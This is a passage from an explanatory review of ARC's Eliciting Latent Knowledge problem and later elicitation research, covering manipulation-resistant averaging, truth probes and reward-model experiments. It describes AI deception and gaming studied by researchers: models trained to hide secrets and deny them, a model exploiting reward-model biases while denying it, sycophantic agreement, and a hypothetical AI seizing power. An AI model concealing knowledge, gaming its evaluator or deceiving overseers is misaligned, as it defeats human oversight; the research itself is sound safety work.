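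The report connects this to the chain with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the best way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for baking delicious cakes, rated from 1 to 10. Once this AI, Cakey, is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. Christiano and colleagues hoped to get the knowledge Cakey would have gained, but without training Cakey. They would search for instructions that let people, with AI help, bake equally good cakes. If those instructions contained an opaque model of the world, the researchers would use ELK to connect it to human concepts such as being alive. People could then score predicted futures by a rule that keeps humans safe, preserves options and defers to future people, and use those scores to train the reward for a new AI. ARC thought much of the plan's difficulty lay in the ELK step.

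Another commenter asked Christiano about people who truly want to hurt others to get ahead, and might each have an AI to amplify that wish. Christiano replied that he would be happy if AI gave people time, space and safety to work out what they want, and kept options open in the meantime. He said ARC's work was no substitute for people deciding how to reflect and what to value. He wanted people to choose when and how AI takes part in that process, without competition forcing them to rush. He largely leaves the commenter's worry unanswered, since some people may still want to hurt others after reflecting as much as they care to.

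### Manipulation that nobody can recognise

An AI might find it easier to make future people easy to please than to gather resources for them. To prevent this, ARC proposes that people judge worlds other than their own. The AI then can't improve a world's score by manipulating its inhabitants, because other people judge it.

Influences that look harmless both before and afterwards are harder to deal with. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for a woman to watch. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. She can look back and find nothing wrong. Plain questions about what happened to her don't help, because "she watched an advertisement" is a true and unremarkable answer.

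Christiano and colleagues rely on the manipulation being rare unless somebody is aiming for it, and don't ask the AI to recognise it. Suppose she could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements, all equally harmless as far as she can tell, and only one would make her love paperclips. Suppose also that the 1,000 possible versions of her, one for each advertisement, score two futures from 0 to 100.

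| Who gives the score | Future full of paperclips | Ordinary good future |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 999 other viewers | 0 | 100 |
| The viewer of the marketer's advertisement | 100 | 0 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

An AI will fill the world with paperclips if it consults only the woman who saw the marketer's advertisement, but not if it averages over all the possible viewers. Before she watched anything, she had no reason to prefer one advertisement to another, so she has no reason to give the marketer's choice special weight. Averaging protects her even if nobody ever finds out how the advertisement works.

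Wei Dai asked why the method wouldn't also filter out good arguments, such as a friend's argument that ought to change a person's mind. Christiano answered that, if all went well, it would filter out anything that significantly changed her values unless she specifically wanted that influence. If she can't tell whether her friend is helping or manipulating her, the method can't help her find out. She could refuse to talk to anyone she doesn't already trust, but that is a large sacrifice for protection from advertisements.

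The average can also be wrong. The report gives the example of the air people breathe. Suppose that a slightly different mix of gases does no obvious harm but drives people mad too gradually for an observer to notice. If 990 of 1,000 possible atmospheres have this effect, the sane people in ordinary air are the exception, as the paperclip enthusiast was, and the average favours the conclusions of people who have gone mad.

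So ARC treats the average as a default that a good argument can override. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions people are adapted to. An AI could use this rule without knowing why strange air harms the mind. Where it was unsure, it could shield people from a change or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. It could not just trust whatever would have happened without its intervention, because someone else may have arranged that to manipulate people. Christiano and colleagues saw the atmosphere case as a general challenge of rapid technological change, separate from alignment. Still, handling it requires some of the judgement that averaging was meant to avoid, because someone has to decide which new conditions are enough like the old ones.

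Averaging also requires counterfactual predictions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. An AI can make these relatively easily when it considers many actions of its own and predicts the consequences of each. To protect the woman from the marketer, though, it needs to know what she would have concluded after watching advertisements that the marketer considered and rejected. The AI may know only that a clever adversary exists, without being able to name any option the adversary considered. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the abstract reasoning an AI uses to predict the effects of an adversary's choices would also cover the options the adversary didn't choose, but thought this "far from certain".

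The problem gets worse with two manipulators. In his exchange with Dai, Christiano described two AIs that both push a person towards the same view, so that if one fails the other succeeds. If the AI varies only one manipulator's decision, the person reaches the same view every time, so averaging the results doesn't help detect the manipulation. The AI would have to vary both decisions together, and Christiano didn't know whether that was realistic. ARC thought it fairly plausible that counterfactuals would remain an open problem even after someone solved narrow ELK.

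### Does it matter how people learn the facts?

The plan depends on people judging well once they have the relevant facts. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, one reader objected that there is no single "state of knowing all the facts", and that even in mildly interesting cases, different ways of giving someone the facts can lead to different verdicts. For example, a woman deciding whether to trust a future version of herself might say yes if she first hears how happy that person is, but no if she first hears which friends that person has dropped.

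The commenter thinks it would be reasonable to average over the ways of informing her when people tend to reach a few sensible answers. But averaging would not always help, because sometimes people care about how they receive information and would call the average biased. In other cases their answers don't converge at all, and the commenter thinks the AI should then recognize that people can't judge the question well and give their opinion little weight.

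ARC replied that it only asks an AI not to give unambiguously bad answers. An answer is probably good enough if there is any way of revealing the facts that would lead a person to defensibly agree with the AI. ARC also pointed out that ELK doesn't involve asking how good an outcome is, and invited the commenter to name a case where people might reasonably disagree but a wrong answer from the AI would be catastrophic.

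Charlie Steiner, another participant in the thread, took this as a request for cases in which people would sometimes make catastrophic judgements, and he thought such cases exist. In his view, stumbling into one might not be fatal, but an AI that searches for plans people approve of may be pushed towards the limits of their judgement. Ramana Kumar thought the problem was real but that ARC had only set it aside, because ELK already fails in cases where it makes little difference how a person came to a belief.

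Kumar's reading seems right for ELK, since whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on the order in which the owner hears things. ARC's reply is less convincing for the chain of delegation, where every link is a judgement about whom to trust. If one defensible way of presenting the facts is enough, an AI comparing thousands of futures can look for one whose flaws go unnoticed under some particular presentation. In the same reply, ARC conceded that "there are still lots of reasonable objections" to the report's treatment of narrow elicitation and subtle manipulation.

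## What later research on elicitation tried and found

ARC's work on ELK was almost entirely theoretical. Since late 2022, other researchers have tested related ideas on language models, and the word "elicitation" has acquired a wider meaning. In ARC's sense, elicitation means getting a model to report facts truthfully when people can't check them. In the wider sense, it means drawing out any ability or preference that a model acquired in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. For example, using a little extra training to make a model good at marking maths homework counts as elicitation in the wider sense but not in ARC's, because any teacher could check the marks.

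Some of the wider work credits ARC. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, presents its experiments as a general way to study problems like ELK, and cites ARC for the worry that a model trained by people may learn to imitate them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) calls its method a special case of the OpenAI setup but doesn't cite the ELK report, so any influence from ARC is indirect. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) looks for knowledge that a model has but does not verbalise. This is close to ARC's problem, though the paper doesn't cite the report either. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses "latent knowledge" for concepts from pretraining in general.

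A human simulator can do perfectly on any task that people judge correctly, so an experiment bears on ARC's problem only if it includes cases where a human simulator and a direct translator would answer differently. The experimenters must know the truth in those cases to score the answers, but they also have to arrange for someone in the experiment not to know it.

### ARC turns to explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first asked for outside help with ELK by offering prizes. An early round paid $70,000 to eight people. The main competition, held in January and February 2022, offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

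By November 2022 ARC was working on formal explanations of what models do. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano explored whether one could detect when a model produces its usual output for an unusual reason. On an ordinary day, the vault's predictor forecasts a diamond on the screen because the diamond will be there. If a plan tampers with the camera, the forecast looks the same but arises differently inside the network. If researchers could explain the ordinary forecasts well enough, they could flag any forecast that the explanation doesn't cover. The owner could then reject the plan behind it without anyone translating the predictor's concepts.

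Full proofs about a large network are infeasible, so ARC wanted a looser kind of argument that a computer could still evaluate. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* starts by treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. If two parts of a network are each active on 10% of inputs, the first estimate is that both are active together on 1%. That estimate can rise if someone shows that both parts respond to the same feature. ARC called the open problem of formalizing this reasoning central to its approach to ELK.

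In posts from December 2022, Christiano asked whether it is possible to explain a model's behaviour efficiently and to distinguish different mechanisms efficiently. In spring 2025 David Matolcsi published a series on obstacles in ARC's agenda, with posts on finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. The last topic is close to the programme Winer described in 2026. Estimates of rare failures could be very useful, but the owner could not learn from them where her diamond is.

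Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that a reporter would keep working after a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. The jump might not come from gradient descent, much as human technology accumulated through culture rather than genes. Developers might then be unable to correct the AI by further training, and its concepts might also become unreadable. Soares imagined an observer who scans the brains of mammals throughout evolution and learns to decode the visual cortex. He expected a reporter with comparable skills to fail when the AI's abilities began to extend far beyond its training.

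Christiano replied that this was too vague to work on. ARC wants to update the reporter along with the model, so the task is to turn a reporter that is good before a training step into one that is good after it. He listed other ways abilities could arise, such as a search the model runs internally or new ways of thinking it designs for itself. He thought some of these were real problems but saw no reason to think any was fatal. He asked Soares to describe a particular computation that would keep tracking the world in new situations while the reporter stopped tracking the computation. Another participant objected that stating the problem concretely may itself be the hard part. Christiano answered that he wanted examples, not a formal statement, and that existing proposals already fail for more basic reasons.

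Asking for a mechanism is a sensible way to choose what to work on, because researchers can't tell what to fix from an objection without one. It is less reassuring as a defence of ELK, since ARC wants a method that works in every case, and failing to think of a counterexample doesn't show that none exists.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model takes to be true without using any correct answers. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that answers yes and one that answers no, and recorded its internal activity for each. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to give each text a probability of being true. Their method,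 contrast-consistent search, minimises

loss = (*p*<sub>yes</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>))² + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. With one model, adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not hurt the probe. Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prompt may simply have confused the model. They also contrasted their work with ARC's worst-case problem and did not test models that lie.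 People could answer the questions, so a human simulator would have done as well as a direct translator.

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this loss doesn't single out truth. Suppose a probe gives 1 to whichever answer a person called Alice believes and 0 to the other. The two probabilities add up to 1 and are as far apart as possible, so the loss is zero no matter how often Alice is wrong.

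They then showed that this happens in practice. They gave a model film reviews and added to each a randomly chosen statement that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The prompt introduced her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probe learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive, although the model's activity reflected both. In another test, the prompt described only Alice's general position, and almost half the probes still learned her opinion on the topic that position affected.

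Here a person's opinion and the truth do differ, the researchers knew both, and the probe's output matched the opinion. This closely resembles ARC's human simulator, although nobody had trained the probe on Alice's judgements. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

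### Models that give wrong answers

Probes do better when researchers have correct answers to some easy questions. To extend ARC's approach, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. In one set of sums, for example, Bob accepts a total only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest questions with Bob in the prompt.

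A probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks the model's upcoming answer would fit Alice's questions equally well. They would disagree only about Bob's questions, just as ARC's two reporters disagree only about undetectable thefts. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a true statement above a false one. A probe trained on Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on Bob's hard questions, and one trained and tested on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. A simple anomaly detector also distinguished Bob's questions from Alice's, with a score of 0.95.

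This is encouraging, because training on easy truths usually favoured the probe that tracks the truth, and ARC had argued that in the worst case it might not. But Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, whereas ARC worried about a reporter that uses a whole model of human reasoning. Probes on the network's later layers also sometimes tracked the model's answers instead of the truth.

Later studies use models that hide something even when asked about it. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third adapted its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret using elicitation techniques. The best techniques used only the trained model's input and output text. They succeeded over 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, but mostly failed for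 the secret word.

Techniques that read the model's internal activity helped less, partly because a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret. In an earlier draft, these techniques looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the narrow training data had biased the model's activity towards it. The researchers corrected this by mixing in unrelated conversations. They knew the secrets because they had planted them, and a reader can't infer a secret from a bare refusal. But they didn't train a reporter on human judgements, so nothing in the experiment encouraged a human simulator to develop.

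Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, did train a reporter. They added extra parameters that they switch on after the model has answered, so that the model reviews its own response. They tested the reporter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in the system that scores it, and to deny doing so. One of these biases favours responses that mention countries' populations.

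| Reviewer | Biased responses it flags | Unbiased responses it clears |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the reporter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary version of the model, reading the response | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The trained reporter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary version judges only by what a reader can see, so it is a fair stand-in for a human simulator. It missed more than half the biased responses. The reporter often named the exact bias, although the data Dietz and colleagues trained it on contained none of the biases. The reporter therefore drew on knowledge that the outside reader lacked.

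But the reporter may not have read what the model was computing as the model wrote. The biases are stored in the model's parameters, and anyone who knew them could look for them in the finished text. The researchers also trained each version of the reporter only once, and they tried two to four wordings of the instruction to review and reported the best result.

### Drawing out human preferences

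If pretraining has already taught a model what people want, a little imperfect supervision should be enough to elicit that knowledge. A reward model is the natural place to test this. It learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and developers then use its scores to train a chatbot.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI let a small model stand in for fallible people. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, making mistakes as it did so. A large model, the student, learned from those labels. The researchers measured

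gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the score of the large model when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when training also reinforced its confidence in its own answers. Reward models recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%. At 10%, a student in the example above would get 62% right. Extra training on the text of the responses, without any preference labels, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

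In this experiment, imitating the supervisor and doing the task sometimes give different answers, and the students did copy some of the small model's errors. But OpenAI's team warned that imitation may be easier to avoid here than it will be with people, because pretraining teaches a model much more about how people think than about the errors of a small model. For reward models, the "correct" labels were themselves human preferences, so a perfect simulator of the human raters would have got a perfect score.

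By 2025 reward modelling looked less difficult. Wen and colleagues had a pretrained model label the examples itself, without a supervisor. Their method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Training on human or benchmark labels | Wen and colleagues' method | Contrast-consistent search |
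|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | not given |

People guessed the blogger's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so a model that simulated their guesses would have scored about 60%. The method scored nearly 80%, and the researchers could check this because the bloggers had stated their gender. The comparison of responses allows no such check, because a majority vote among four people decided which answer counted as correct.

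Wen and colleagues also tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet after pretraining but before any further training. They gave it 5,000 comparisons between responses and told it only that the better one is more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on its labels and used that to train a chatbot. On average, the chatbot scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

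This is the best evidence so far for the elicitation view of alignment, the idea that pretrained models already have the necessary knowledge of human values. However, another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so the experiment shows that the chatbot meets an existing standard of good behaviour. It provides little evidence about cases where that standard is wrong.

The method also can't find a preference that nothing in the model's training suggests. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produces the data well. A model may have learned what people generally like, but it can't predict an individual's unusual taste until she reveals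 it.

Later tests were less favourable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argued that the usual datasets are too easy. The researchers built datasets in which another feature stands out more than truth, one answer is much more common than the other, or some questions have no well-defined answer. No technique they tried did reliably well on any of these, and combining techniques helped only partly. ARC had excluded questions without a definite answer from ELK, but such questions are especially common when the subject is values. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines a related weakness, which is that the gains reward models make by learning from a weaker model may not survive a change in preferences.

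### Knowing better but answering badly

A model may know what a good answer is and still give a bad one because training rewarded bad answers. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite ELK as a motivation for their method. They tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, and after training they tell it that the evaluator is ideal.

In one experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit sum, and the model says whether it is right. If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* represents how easily the evaluator is misled. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When *s* is 1.2, the model earns more by agreeing that 3 + 4 = 8 than by correcting it. If the values of *s* are evenly spread, they average 1, so a model that doesn't know *s* earns as much on average by agreeing with a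 wrong answer as by correcting it.

The researchers told the model the value of *s* during training, then tested it with *s* set to 0, a value it had never seen. It agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without this information. The results varied greatly, and three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small model on politically slanted articles, told it the slant of each one, and then asked it for unbiased writing. An AI grader rated 82.0% of the model's responses even-handed before this training, 64.8% after it, and 49.8% after training on the same articles without the labels. The slanted articles had therefore suppressed an ability the model already had, and the labels recovered a little under half of the loss. The researchers treat the result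 only as an indication because the grader came from the same family of models as the AI that wrote the articles.

In the arithmetic experiment, the truth sometimes differs from what an easily misled evaluator would accept, and everyone knows the correct sums. But with a strict evaluator, the model may have learned either to tell the truth or to say whatever that evaluator would believe. Both rules give the same answer because a strict evaluator knows that 3 + 4 is not 8. They would differ only on a question that the model can answer but that even the strictest evaluator it can simulate would get wrong, such as whether a thief nobody can detect has taken the diamond.
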